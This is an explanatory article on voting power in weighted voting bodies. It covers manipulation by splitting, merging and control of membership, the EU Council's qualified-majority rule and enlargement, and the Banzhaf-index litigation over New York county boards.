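If a member splits in two and both parts keep voting together, the same proposals pass as before, so the split gains them nothing in a council that only votes yes or no. They can gain when the members divide money according to their power shares, when each part bargains separately, or when a rule counts members as well as votes.

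Aziz and colleagues prove that a member that splits in two can at most double its share under either the normalised Banzhaf or the Shapley–Shubik index. The possible loss is much larger and grows with the number of members. Changing the quota by one vote can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose three members have two votes each, and one of them splits into two members with one vote each. At a quota of 6, the split raises their combined Shapley–Shubik share from 33.3% to 50%. At 5, it lowers the share to 16.7%, and at 4 the share doesn't change.

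The number of parts also matters. In [6; 5, 5], each member has half the power. A member that splits in two raises its combined share to two-thirds, but one that splits into five members with one vote each cuts it to one-sixth. The two indices can also move in opposite directions. In [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], splitting the first member into two members with one vote each lowers its combined Shapley–Shubik share from 40% to 33.3% but raises its combined normalised Banzhaf share from 29.4% to 33.3%.

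Deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard under both indices, but Aziz and colleagues doubt that this protects anyone in practice. They generated random bodies of 5 to 24 members and tried every way of splitting one member in two. At least one split raised the member's Shapley–Shubik share in more than 95.5% of the bodies, and its normalised Banzhaf share in more than 92.5%. Most splits did harm, however, so a member who chose one at random would usually lose. The test also counted gains as small as 0.2 percentage points, and the members all had fairly similar weights, so the results show only that small gains are easy to find.

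Merging has similar effects. A member that takes over another never loses Shapley–Shubik share, but a voluntary merger can leave the partners with a smaller share than they had in total before. Under unanimity, for example, two of four equal members together hold half the power before merging and a third afterward.

Someone who controls the rules or the membership can also shift power in other ways. Aziz and colleagues mention work by Zuckerman and others on changing the quota while the weights stay fixed. The earlier committee with 4, 2 and 1 votes shows how much power can shift when the quota changes by one vote.

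### How hard is manipulation to compute?

*False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (2013) shows that these problems are even harder than NP-hardness implies. Splitting into a fixed number of parts and merging are both among the hardest problems in the class PP. Problems in this class ask whether at least half of a huge number of possibilities have some property. The exact difficulty of splitting into any number of parts is still unknown.

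Choosing which members to add is harder still. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2024), in *Control by Adding Players*, extend their earlier Banzhaf result to the Shapley–Shubik index. Under both indices, the problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains the entire polynomial hierarchy, whether the aim is to change an existing member's power or keep it the same. Kaczmarek and Rothe (2025), in *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete*, prove that choosing which members to remove is also NP^PP-complete when the aim is to lower another member's absolute Banzhaf index, stop it from rising or keep it the same.

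They argue that this gives real protection against manipulation, because modern software can solve many NP-hard problems but not those in such a large class. The protection is weak for an ordinary council, where there are few possible newcomers and the weights are small. Nine applicants can form 511 groups of newcomers, and a computer can calculate everyone's power under each one. The designer should do this before adopting the rule, since any member with an interest in who joins first can do it too.

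### What to write into the rules

The simplest protection is to express the quota as a share of the votes instead of a fixed number. Kaczmarek and Rothe use the example of six members with 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 votes and a quota of 8. Suppose a member with three votes leaves. If the quota stays at 8, it rises from 62% to 80% of all votes, and the share of coalitions that can pass a proposal falls from 37.5% to 15.6%. The absolute Banzhaf index of a member with two votes falls from 25% to 18.75%. If the quota is instead set at 61% of the votes, rounded up, it falls to 7. Then 28.1% of coalitions can pass a proposal, and the same member's index rises from 25% to 31.25%.

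Rounding still causes jumps when a rule counts members. In the European Union's Council, 55% of the member states rounds up to 15 whether there are 27 members or 26. Kovács and colleagues cite a finding that another exit would therefore help small countries and harm large ones. A designer can find such jumps by calculating the quota for every size the body might reach.

The weights also need a formula, a named source for the population or capital figures, and recalculation both on a fixed date and whenever a member joins or leaves. The new weights should take effect automatically unless a large majority votes to stop them. Otherwise the members who would lose power can hold up the change, as the United States can in the International Monetary Fund.

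Even when a formula sets the votes, a country whose population has grown can lose power, which is an example of the paradox of redistribution. To prevent this, the rules can fix the target for power and require a new search for weights at each recalculation. They must then also name the index, the measure of error and a way to choose between equally good results, or members could argue over the weights every time. Keeping the old weights until their error passes a stated limit is also sensible, because a tiny change in population could otherwise make a member null.

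The formula determines whether a country gains votes by splitting. If votes are proportional to population, the parts of a divided country have the same total as before. If votes follow the square root of population, a country of four million that becomes two countries of two million gains 41% more votes. With one vote per member, the same split doubles its votes. Formulas that favour small members therefore reward splitting and penalise merging.

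The extra votes may be fair if the new countries really do form their opinions separately, but not if a member has divided only on paper. The rules can therefore treat the successors of a divided member as one member, sharing its old votes, until the other members admit them separately by the vote that any new applicant needs. A company can similarly treat all shares under common control as one holding. This matters most if the company limits the votes of any one shareholder, because an owner could otherwise avoid the limit by spreading shares over several companies.

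## Worked case: the Council of the European Union

The Council of the European Union is made up of ministers from the 27 member states and passes most EU laws jointly with the European Parliament. The states range in population from about half a million in Malta to about 84 million in Germany. The Council has changed its voting rule several times since 1958, when Luxembourg was a null member.

### The present rule and the votes it replaced

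A proposal from the European Commission passes by qualified majority if at least 55% of the states vote for it, now 15 of the 27, and those states contain at least 65% of the Union's population. An abstention counts as a no vote. The Council of the EU's official guide, *Qualified majority*, estimates that about 80% of EU legislation passes this way.

A further clause requires at least four states to block a proposal, so a proposal opposed by only three passes even if they contain more than 35% of the population. On the population figures that Petróczy and Csató use, 21 groups of three states could block a proposal without this clause, and 14 of them contain both Germany and France. Because the clause changes the result for only 21 of 134 million coalitions, Petróczy and Csató leave it out of their calculations. Leaving it out makes almost no difference to an index, but the clause matters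 more in practice, because three large governments are more likely than a random trio to oppose everyone else.

A proposal needs votes from 20 states instead of 15 if it does not come from the Commission or the Union's foreign policy chief. Decisions on foreign policy, indirect taxes, the Union's finances and the admission of new members require unanimity, though an abstention does not block them.

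From November 2004 to October 2014, each state had a fixed number of votes, which governments had negotiated in the Treaty of Nice. Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom had 29 each, Spain and Poland had 27 each, and Malta had the fewest, with 3. When the Union had 27 members, a proposal from the Commission needed 255 of the 345 votes and a majority of the states. Any government could also ask for a check that the states voting yes represented at least 62% of the Union's population.

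Under the Treaty of Nice, a country's votes grew roughly as the square root of its population. An exact square-root division of the 345 votes would have given Germany 33 votes instead of 29, Poland 22 instead of 27, Romania 17 instead of 14 and Malta 2 instead of 3, and would have left Belgium with 12. Poland gained the most from the difference, with only two votes fewer than Germany, which had more than twice as many people.

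Each enlargement also reopened the bargaining over votes. *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council* (Ehin, 2025) describes how Germany argued for a rule based on population and how governments took twelve years to agree on one. They signed the Treaty of Lisbon in 2007 but delayed the new rule until November 2014 to win over reluctant states. Poland's alternative, the square-root votes of the Jagiellonian compromise, had failed. The population figures now change every year without a negotiation, but no country has yet joined under the new rule.

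The new rule also made it easier to pass proposals. Petróczy and Csató find that 13.2% of all coalitions can now win. The population test is harder to meet, since about 35% of coalitions contain at least 15 states but only about 18% contain at least 65% of the population. Under the Nice rule, a bell-curve estimate suggests that only about 2% of coalitions had at least 255 votes. According to Kovács and colleagues, Felsenthal and Machover judged the Nice rule roughly fair to citizens but thought its quotas high enough to paralyse the Council. Many people feared gridlock after ten countries joined in 2004, but Ehin reports that it did not happen. As in the International Monetary Fund, governments usually settle their differences before a vote.

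### Does the rule share power fairly?

In the table, the population and Shapley–Shubik figures come from Petróczy and Csató. The Banzhaf shares come from Kovács and colleagues, who used populations from a year later. Each state's square-root target is the square root of its population divided by the sum of these square roots for all the states.

| State | Population | Shapley–Shubik | Square-root target | Normalised Banzhaf |
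|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.59% | 17.87% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| France | 15.16% | 13.60% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| Spain | 10.60% | 9.15% | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| Poland | 8.41% | 6.84% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Romania | 4.25% | 3.83% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Belgium | 2.60% | 2.62% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Latvia | 0.42% | 1.05% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Malta | 0.12% | 0.83% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

Under the linear Shapley rule, the first two columns should match. Germany is 4% short of its target and Poland is 19% short, while Malta has about seven times its target. The Council's voting rule gives too much power to the 20 states from Belgium downwards, which together contain about a quarter of the population, and too little to the seven largest. To meet the targets, 7.7% of the total power would have to move from the 20 smaller states to the seven largest.

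Under the square-root rule, which compares the last two columns instead, Germany has about a fifth too much power. France, Italy, Spain and the seven smallest states have slightly too much. The fifteen states from Poland down to Ireland have too little, and Croatia, the next state down, is almost exactly on target. Meeting this target would mean moving 7.6% of the power between states, so the present rule misses both targets by nearly the same amount.

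Germany's result depends on which standard is used, and so does Belgium's, which is on target under one and 18% short under the other. Under both standards, Poland, Romania and the Netherlands have too little power and the seven smallest states have too much. A designer who can't decide between the standards could still move power from those seven states to the other three.

Germany's share is 18% under the Shapley–Shubik index and 12% under the Banzhaf index because the population test and the states test matter to different degrees in each. Under Shapley–Shubik, all states share the same probability of voting yes. The population test is in doubt when that probability is near 65%, but about 17 or 18 states will then usually be in favour, so the states test is already met. Power therefore follows population fairly closely. Under Banzhaf, each state is equally likely to vote yes or no, so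 the number in favour is near the threshold of 15 much more often, and Malta counts as much as Germany on the states test.

The welfare approach adds a reason for the high population threshold. Under Barberà and Jackson's formula, 65% is the right quota if opponents of a change typically have 1.86 times as much at stake as its supporters. But the formula does not justify a separate count of states. The Council's rule also violates degressive proportionality, since the Shapley–Shubik figures give Germany more power per person than France, Italy, Spain or Poland.

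### What other thresholds would do

Petróczy and Csató recalculated the Shapley–Shubik indices for every population threshold from 51% to 80%, combined with every states threshold from 11 to 20. A higher population threshold generally helps the large states, and a higher states threshold helps the small ones. Raising or lowering both thresholds together therefore changes how easily the Council can reach a decision but leaves the shares of power almost unchanged. The table shows the present rule and the five alternatives that come closest to its distribution of power.

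| Population needed | States needed | Coalitions that win | Largest loss of power, relative to the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 15 | 13.2% | (present rule) |
| 61% | 14 | 20.8% | 2.0% (Spain) |
| 64% | 15 | 14.2% | 2.5% (Poland) |
| 72% | 17 | 4.2% | 3.2% (Austria) |
| 57% | 13 | 30.1% | 3.2% (Germany) |
| 67% | 16 | 8.8% | 3.2% (Romania) |

The best-known proposal does much worse. In September 2023, a Franco-German expert group suggested setting both thresholds at 60%. This would require 17 of the 27 states, and only 12.4% of coalitions have at least that many, so no population threshold could make the Council as decisive as it is now. With the population threshold also at 60%, the share of winning coalitions falls to 8.4%. The change also strongly favours small states. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of inequality between the states' power, would fall by more than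 two-thirds. Ehin explains that the group wanted to make majority voting more acceptable to small states, so that they would give up their vetoes in other areas. The proposal would make majority voting more acceptable to them, but it would give more power to the seven smallest states, which already have too much under both fairness targets.

The rule of 61% and 14 states looks like the best of the alternatives, because 14 of 27 is a bare majority of states and so is easy to justify. The rule of 57% and 13 states is more decisive, but it would let a minority of the states outvote the majority. Neither change would make the distribution of power fairer, because both rules were chosen to keep it as it is. The gain in decisiveness is also smaller if governments tend to agree. If they share a random probability of voting yes, going from 65% and 15 states to 61% and 14 raises the share of proposals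 that pass by only a few percentage points.

Petróczy and Csató also find that every rule more decisive than the present one reduces power for either most of the states or most of the population. With a 62% population threshold and a requirement of 14 states, for example, 12 states containing 78.5% of the population would gain. A treaty change needs every government's agreement, so the size of the largest loss probably matters more than the number of states that gain. Poland is a difficult case because its power hardly responds to the population threshold near 60% and reaches its share of the population under very few of the rules tested. A possible reason, they suggest, is that no other state is close to Poland in size, so it is hard to replace in a coalition.

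### Brexit and the next new members

The table shows how many states a proposal needs, after rounding up, as the Union grows or shrinks, and the share of all coalitions that contain at least that many states.

| Members | States needed | As a share of members | Coalitions with enough states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 15 | 57.7% | 27.9% |
| 27 | 15 | 55.6% | 35.1% |
| 28 | 16 | 57.1% | 28.6% |
| 29 | 16 | 55.2% | 35.6% |
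| 30 | 17 | 56.7% | 29.2% |
| 31 | 18 | 58.1% | 23.7% |
| 33 | 19 | 57.6% | 24.3% |
| 36 | 20 | 55.6% | 30.9% |

When the United Kingdom left in 2020, the number of states needed fell from 16 to 15, and each remaining state's share of the population rose. Both changes helped the large states. Ehin cites a study in which Gábor used the Banzhaf index and found that about 90% of the British voting power went to Germany, France, Spain, Poland and Italy. In another study, Kóczy found that the smallest states lost influence and that the Council became better able to act.

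The next country to join could reverse part of this. Montenegro would add about 0.14% to the Union's population but raise the number of states needed from 15 to 16. The number would stay at 16 if Albania then joined, and rise to 18 if Ukraine and Moldova followed. These four countries were the furthest along at the start of December 2026, according to The New Union Post's *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (2026). Montenegro closed two more chapters of its accession talks on 19 November 2026, leaving ten to complete, slightly behind the Commission's schedule (The New Union Post, *Montenegro inches forward in nail-biting EU negotiations*, 2026). Ukraine and Moldova had opened 24 of the 33 chapters by mid-October.

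Kovács and colleagues studied two larger enlargements. In the first, the six Western Balkan countries join: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia. The population grows by only 3.9%, but a proposal needs 19 states instead of 15. Large states lose power. The smallest current members gain power even though the newcomers take 7.2% of the total by the Shapley–Shubik index and 12% by the Banzhaf index, which is an example of the paradox of new members. Some gains are tiny. Latvia's Banzhaf share rises by about 0.02 percentage points (the paper prints 2), and its Shapley–Shubik share doesn't change.

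In the second scenario, Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia also join. The number of states needed rises by only one more, to 20, while the population is 14.5% larger than today. Every current member loses some of its share of the power. Germany's Shapley–Shubik share falls from 18.1% to 15.6%, roughly in line with its share of the population. Ukraine has the fifth-largest share, 6.8%, just ahead of Poland with 6.1%.

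Ukraine's rank depends on a 2022 population figure of nearly 41 million, which the war has made unreliable. Ukraine would fall to sixth place if its population were below Poland's, which is about 37 million. The expected order of accession has also changed since the study. Georgia's government suspended its application in 2024, and Ukraine and Moldova may now join before some of the Western Balkan countries. A designer would therefore do better to recalculate the indices for the countries likely to join next than to rely on either scenario.

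A new member's size affects other members' voting power, as does the total number of members. If Turkey, whose accession talks have stalled, joined the EU, the five largest current members would lose almost 20% of their voting power, according to a study by Kirsch cited by Petróczy and Csató.

### When governments vote together

Kovács and colleagues also calculated the power of alliances whose members always vote the same way. The table compares each alliance's power as a bloc with the sum of its members' separate shares. The Weimar Triangle is France, Germany and Poland. The Visegrád group is the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. The Nordic group here is Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden.

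| Alliance | Banzhaf, separate | Banzhaf, as a bloc | Shapley–Shubik, separate | Shapley–Shubik, as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | 22.3% | 18.4% | 31.7% | 41.1% |
| Weimar Triangle | 28.5% | 21.7% | 38.4% | 49.6% |
| Six founding states | 39.7% | 38.0% | 50.3% | 58.6% |
| Visegrád group | 14.3% | 14.9% | 13.0% | 14.4% |
| Nordic group | 13.4% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 10.7% |

When France and Germany unite, their combined absolute Banzhaf value stays the same, but their share of the total falls because their alliance makes the other states pivotal more often. They therefore appear to lose power when it is measured by that share.

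The Visegrád group has four states and 14% of the population, while Germany is one state with 19%. If the group votes as one, the Banzhaf index ranks it above Germany, but the Shapley–Shubik index ranks Germany first. The Nordic group is a more extreme case, with six states but only 6% of the population. It comes first under Banzhaf and fourth under Shapley–Shubik, behind Germany, France and Italy. In both cases, Banzhaf gives relatively more weight to the number of states, and Shapley–Shubik to population.

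Voting records don't settle which ranking is right. In 2008, 128 of the Council's 147 decisions were unanimous, far more than either index assumes. But Ehin points out that governments expecting to lose often join the majority, so the records exaggerate how much governments agree. The alliances are also looser than the calculation assumes. The Visegrád governments acted together on migration but disagreed over Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

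Ehin checked which groups could block a proposal if the EU grew to 30, 33 or 36 members. In each case, Germany, France and Italy could do so with any one other state. The 13 states that have joined since 2004 can block proposals now, because the other 14 are one short of the number needed to pass them. They would lose this ability in all three cases unless newcomers voted with them. With 36 members, the 20 formerly communist countries together could block any proposal, but they could pass nothing without large western states, because they would have only 32% of the population.

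### Reform proposals in late 2026

Most of the reform debate concerns unanimity rather than the two thresholds. France, Germany and the Netherlands worry that new members might block policies as Hungary did under its former prime minister Viktor Orbán, according to European Western Balkans' *European Council to discuss enlargement policy reforms on 15 October* (2026). A single new member could not do this under the 55–65 rule, but it could under unanimity, where each of the 27 states has a veto and 3.7% of the power. Hungary's reluctance also delayed accession talks with Ukraine, which moved ahead in October 2026 after Hungary dropped its objections.

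If a decision moved from unanimity to a qualified majority, Malta's Shapley–Shubik share would fall from 3.7% to 0.8% and Germany's would rise from 3.7% to 17.9%. Proposals that Malta supports would be more likely to pass, because under unanimity only one of the 134 million possible combinations of votes passes a proposal. But Malta could no longer be sure of blocking what it opposes. Governments that care more about preventing bad decisions than about passing good ones have a reason to keep the veto, and Ehin reports that many small and newer states fear being outvoted on vital interests. She expects little reform unless the large states offer them something in return.

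The treaties contain a passerelle, or bridging clause, that lets governments switch some decisions to qualified majority without rewriting the treaties, but only if they agree unanimously. Duff (2026), in *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union*, recalls that in 2024 the Commission admitted there was no consensus on how to govern a Union of more than 30 members. The obstacle may be smaller for the intermediate stages of accession talks. The political scientist Nikolaos Tzifakis points out in BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?* that the unanimity requirement at these stages comes from each candidate's negotiating framework, not the treaties.

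The proposals on qualified majority itself favour the small states. In October 2025, the European Parliament approved a report recommending rules that give "more weight" to the smallest members, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves report calling for review of treaties*. This would make the present rule less fair by either fairness target, since the smallest states already have more than their share.

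On 6 October 2026, the Commission published its long-delayed, non-binding reviews of how the Union should prepare for enlargement. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) reports the Commission's conclusion that the Union can admit more members under the existing treaties. If governments accept this, the 55% and 65% thresholds and the jumps from rounding will probably remain when the next members join.

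The Commission also proposed a safeguard under which the Union could suspend a new member's vote in the Council if that member seriously backslid on its commitments. The drafters have to specify whether the suspended state is still included in calculating the 55% and 65% thresholds. If it is, its suspension has the same effect as a no vote on every proposal. When only some states take part in a decision, the Council already calculates both percentages from those states alone. Under this method, with 28 members and one suspended, the number of states needed would fall from 16 to 15.

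## Worked case: New York's county boards and the courts

European Union governments agree on their voting rule among themselves, but in New York State judges have often made the final decision on a county's voting weights. They have therefore had to decide what a fair distribution is and how to measure it.

Until the 1960s, a typical county had a board of supervisors on which each town had one member with one vote, regardless of its population. In Washington County, the largest town had 11,012 people and the smallest 426. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the US Supreme Court required state legislators to represent roughly equal populations ("one person, one vote"), and in 1968 it extended this to local government.

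*Updates and Answers on Redistricting and Re-Weighting County Voting Systems* (LaVigne, Benjamin and colleagues, 2022), a briefing for county officials, describes the two ways to comply. A county could elect a legislature from districts of equal population, or keep its towns and give each supervisor votes to match their town's population. Sixteen of the 57 counties outside New York City still had a weighted board of supervisors in 2022.

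### Nassau County's three null members

Nassau County, on Long Island, had used weighted votes since 1917. In 1964 its board had six members with 115 votes between them, and a motion needed 58 to pass. Hempstead, the largest town, had two supervisors with 31 votes each. Oyster Bay had 28, North Hempstead 21, and the small cities of Long Beach and Glen Cove 2 each. In standard notation, the rule is [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2]. Course notes from UAB and the teaching site Milefoot both give these figures.

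Any two of the three largest members had at least 59 votes, enough to pass a motion. One of them with all three smaller members had at most 56, which was too few. North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove were therefore null members, even though North Hempstead had 18% of the votes. Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*, a textbook reading list, notes that John Banzhaf used the Nassau board in his 1965 article to show that its voting system was unfair.

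### The state court asks for power, not votes

Two years later, the state's highest court relied on that article. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), the New York Court of Appeals considered weights that the boards of Washington and Saratoga Counties had proposed after residents sued them. Washington's plan gave one vote for every 279 people and Saratoga's one for every 600, with extra supervisors for the largest towns. The lower courts had rejected both plans, reasoning that weighted voting left small towns without a real voice.

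The Court of Appeals allowed weighted voting, but a member's chance of casting the decisive vote had to roughly match the member's share of the population. A plan would fail if a supervisor for 60% of the people had 60% of the votes under simple majority, because that supervisor would have all the power. It would also fail if a supervisor for 5% of the people could never cast the decisive vote. The court did not count influence over colleagues, since every legislature has some members who are more persuasive than others.

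The court also put the burden of proof on the boards. Nobody could tell from the weights alone whether a plan met the standard, so a board that wanted weighted voting had to supply a computer analysis. Judge Breitel dissented. He thought that the challengers should have to prove a plan unfair and that the alternatives, very large boards or districts that absorbed small towns, were usually worse.

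Under the *Iannucci* standard, a representative's Banzhaf power should be proportional to the population represented. This suits towns whose residents tend to agree, but not towns whose residents vote independently and at random. The court did not discuss this distinction. It reasoned that someone who represents 5% of the people should have the same power as one of 20 equal members.

### A town with most of the people

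Nassau's difficulty was Hempstead, which had about 56% of the population. In a case that began in 1968, the state courts struck down the county's voting system because Hempstead's supervisors had less than half of the votes. But with more than half, they could together pass anything that needed only a simple majority. The courts' finding that they had less than half does not fit the 62 of 115 votes reported for 1964.

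In 1972 the board responded by raising the quota. According to the Court of Appeals in *Franklin v. Krause*, a computer analyst reviewed over 2,000 combinations of votes and gave 100 of them to the board's attorney, who presented about six to the board. The board chose a plan with 130 votes in total, 70 of them for Hempstead, and 71 needed to pass a motion. A trial judge objected that the representatives of a majority of the people could not act as a majority. The Court of Appeals upheld the plan in 1973, and the US Supreme Court dismissed an appeal the next year.

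The Court of Appeals had subtracted each town's share of the population from its share of the power. North Hempstead was 3.5 points short and Glen Cove 3.8 points over, a range of 7.3 points, which the judges found tolerable. But Glen Cove had 1.8% of the people and 5.6% of the power, about three times its share of the population. When residents challenged the next set of weights in *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors*, they argued that the court should have divided each gap by the town's share of the population, which would have given the 1972 plan a range of 232%. The federal trial judge refused to use that method, and the federal appeals court treated the Supreme Court's 1974 dismissal as having settled the question.

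### The Supreme Court declines the index

The next test concerned New York City's Board of Estimate, which controlled land use and city contracts and shared control of the budget. The mayor and two other citywide officials had two votes each. The presidents of the five boroughs had one vote each, although Brooklyn had 2,230,936 people and Staten Island 352,151. The rule was [6; 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], except on budget decisions, on which the mayor could not vote.

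The city defended this rule with the Banzhaf index. A citywide official is pivotal for 52 of the 128 coalitions that the others can form, and a borough president for 24. The city converted these counts into power shares, divided each official's share by the square root of the population that elected them, and added up the results for each citizen's four representatives. The gap between the best- and worst-represented boroughs was 30.8% of the ideal. Comparing population per borough president gave a gap of 132.9%, and including the citywide officials in that comparison gave 78%.

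The city's figure assumed that residents vote as if by coin toss, which gave a Staten Islander about 1.3 times the influence of a Brooklyn resident. If the chance of deciding a local vote instead falls in proportion to population, which is closer to real elections, the same calculation gives about 2.7 times. The city's opponents could therefore have used the index too.

The US Supreme Court, in *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989), ruled the board unconstitutional. It declined to use the index because the calculation ignored party, race and voting habits and did not show how the board worked from day to day. The Court also thought it unfair for a citizen to vote for only one representative when people in an equally large district nearby can vote for two, regardless of anyone's chance of deciding the outcome. It admitted that its own method was imperfect, but said the method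 at least guaranteed districts of similar size. Justice Blackmun added that even the index's figure of 30.8% was too high, so he would have ruled against the board under either method.

### Two readings of Morris

*Morris* did not involve votes weighted by population, and federal judges disagreed about what it meant for the counties. In *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993), the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York ruled Nassau's weighted board unconstitutional. The board then had 108 votes, with 65 needed for an ordinary majority and 72 for two-thirds.

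The table's two columns for separate voting use pivotal counts that the plaintiffs' expert, Steven Abrams, gave the court. The last two columns use the same votes and quotas but treat Hempstead's two supervisors as one member.

| Town or city | Population | Votes | Banzhaf share, 65 needed | Banzhaf share, 72 needed | 65 needed, Hempstead as a bloc | 72 needed, Hempstead as a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
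| Hempstead | 55.9% | 30 + 28 | 53.8% | 52.2% | 70% | 60% |
| Oyster Bay | 23.1% | 22 | 21.2% | 19.6% | 10% | 20% |
| North Hempstead | 16.5% | 15 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 10% | 20% |
| Long Beach | 2.6% | 7 | 5.8% | 6.5% | 10% | 0 |
| Glen Cove | 1.9% | 6 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0 | 0 |

The county pointed to the fourth column, where no town is more than 3.2 points from its share of the population. Abrams objected that Long Beach had three times Glen Cove's power with only 38% more people, and that Oyster Bay's seven extra votes gave it no extra power when a two-thirds majority was needed. He put the relative deviation at 136%.

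The plaintiffs' best argument was that Hempstead's two supervisors voted together most if not all of the time. The county had calculated each one's power separately and added the two figures. If the supervisors did vote together, Glen Cove was a null member at both quotas and Long Beach was one at the higher quota, which the 1972 and 1982 weights were meant to prevent.

The judge relied mostly on other grounds. He found that most citizens could not understand the system, and he saw no acceptable quota, since a simple majority would let Hempstead control every vote and a higher quota would always leave it underrepresented. He also calculated a deviation of 156% based on the number of people per supervisor. That measure leaves out the weights, so any weighted board with towns of very different sizes would fail it. In 1996 a legislature elected from 19 districts replaced the board.

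Delaware County, in the centre of the state, was more successful in defending weighted voting. Its 19 towns ranged in population from 550 in Bovina to 6,667 in Sidney. Residents argued that *Morris* had outlawed weighted voting. The US District Court for the Northern District of New York rejected that argument in *Roxbury Taxpayers v. Delaware County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1995), and the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit did the same in *Roxbury Taxpayers Alliance v. Delaware County Board of Supervisors* (1996). The appeals court held that *Morris* showed a preference for equal districts but left local governments room for other systems.

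The two *Roxbury* courts compared each town's share of the population with its share of the votes, not its share of the power. Andes was overrepresented by 0.25 points and Sidney underrepresented by 0.67, a total deviation of 0.92 points. This test is easy to apply, but it cannot detect a null member. It worked in Delaware County because no town had close to half of the population and the board had 19 members. A county in New York therefore has to pass two tests, *Iannucci*'s comparison of population with power and *Roxbury*'s comparison of population with votes.

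### Resetting the weights after the 2020 census

Delaware County had three lists of votes, for decisions that needed a simple majority, three-fifths or two-thirds. Sidney had 14.1% of the people and 13.4%, 13.7% and 14.7% of the votes on the three lists. Purely proportional votes would not differ between lists, so someone had evidently adjusted them for voting power. The trial judge nevertheless praised the system for using real votes and populations instead of a theoretical model.

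Several counties still use separate lists of votes for simple and two-thirds majorities. For *Livingston County Weighted Voting* (2022), Bishop, Bezila and Mukherjee wrote a program that calculated the Banzhaf index for about a thousand combinations of votes, and they chose one list for each type of majority. CGR's *Ontario County Weighted Voting* describes the same method for Ontario County.

Genesee County uses one list of voting weights for both quotas. Its nine-member legislature shows that county legislatures, as well as boards of supervisors, can use weighted voting. The members have 200 votes in total, with 101 needed for a simple majority and 134 for a two-thirds majority (Genesee County Legislature, 2022). LaVigne and colleagues used an unnamed county as their example, and its nine districts and 58,388 people fit Genesee. The table combines their population figures with the votes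 in the law, and its power shares are normalised Banzhaf shares calculated from those votes.

| District | Population | Share of population | Votes | Power share, 101 needed | Power share, 134 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,988 | 8.5% | 16 | 8.5% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 7,586 | 13.0% | 26 | 13.1% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 7,274 | 12.5% | 25 | 12.1% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 8,717 | 14.9% | 31 | 14.1% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 7,662 | 13.1% | 26 | 13.1% | 14.1% |
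| 6 | 6,561 | 11.2% | 23 | 10.8% | 10.9% |
| 7 | 5,122 | 8.8% | 17 | 8.8% | 7.2% |
| 8 | 5,155 | 8.8% | 18 | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| 9 | 5,323 | 9.1% | 18 | 9.8% | 8.8% |

Under simple majority, the total error is 3.6 points. If the county had just rounded each district's share of 200 votes, districts 1 and 7 would each have one more vote, districts 4 and 6 would each have one fewer, and the error would be 8.1 points.

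At a quota of 134 votes, the same list has an error of 7.1 points, and districts 1 and 7 have about a sixth less power than their populations justify. A second list could probably reduce the error, but the county would then have to explain two sets of votes to the public. Genesee's compromise is defensible because the two-thirds rule applies to fewer decisions, but a resident of district 7 could fairly ask why the county did not follow Livingston's example.

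### The objections and the replies

The Supreme Court's complaint that the index ignores party and race applies just as much to equal-population districting, which treats a district where one party always wins by 40 points the same as a close one. The Court knew this, and preferred the simpler method because both are incomplete. The index is a weaker measure when applied to citizens, as in New York City's defence, but the *Iannucci* standard applies it only to board members.

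Nassau County answered the complaint about the board's daily work by saying that a supervisor's voting record had no bearing on how many votes the supervisor should have. Felsenthal and Machover give much the same reply to critics of the index. The argument is good for temporary alliances but poor for two supervisors elected by the voters of the same town, because they have a lasting reason to vote alike.

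The objection that citizens cannot understand the system has some merit. Anyone can check a six-member board by listing coalitions, but few people will, and it is harder with 19 members. Equal districts need no such check. They also avoid Nassau's problem with the quota, since Hempstead's representatives can vote on different sides. But state law now limits the gap between the largest and smallest district to 5%, so small towns usually have to share a representative. Keeping every town separate with one vote per member would need a very large board. Delaware County would need about 86 members, one for every 550 people, for Bovina to have its own.

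Weighting votes also leaves some kinds of influence unchanged. The Delaware plaintiffs pointed out that supervisors from small towns could speak in debates and sit on committees as much as anyone else. At a hearing recorded by Saratoga County (2022), a resident opposed a law that would let one supervisor represent 27,500 people, because weighted votes do not give a large town more seats on committees. A county can answer this objection by weighting committee votes or by giving its largest towns several supervisors.

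### What to document for a legal challenge

Under *Iannucci*, the county must prove that its plan is fair, so it should have its evidence ready before anyone sues. In 1989 a state appeals court kept a proposal for weighted voting in neighbouring Suffolk County off the ballot because its supporters had not shown that it would meet the constitutional standard.

The file should start with the population figures, their source and any adjustments. A prison can add to a town's count many people who cannot vote there. *Size of vote dilution and type of government in New York Counties*, from Prisoners of the Census, puts the resulting distortion in Livingston County at 62%, the highest on its list. Bishop and colleagues removed prisoners from the totals before looking for weights.

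For each quota, the file should then show every member's share of the population, votes and power, and name the index used. A Livingston County law in force from 1970 listed each town's voting power beside its votes. The file should also report the deviation between power and population both by subtraction and relative to population, because the choice can decide the case and opponents can present the larger figure if the county omits it. Genesee's range under simple majority is 1.9 points by subtraction but 17% relative to population. The Supreme Court has treated deviations under 10% as minor, though in cases about district size.

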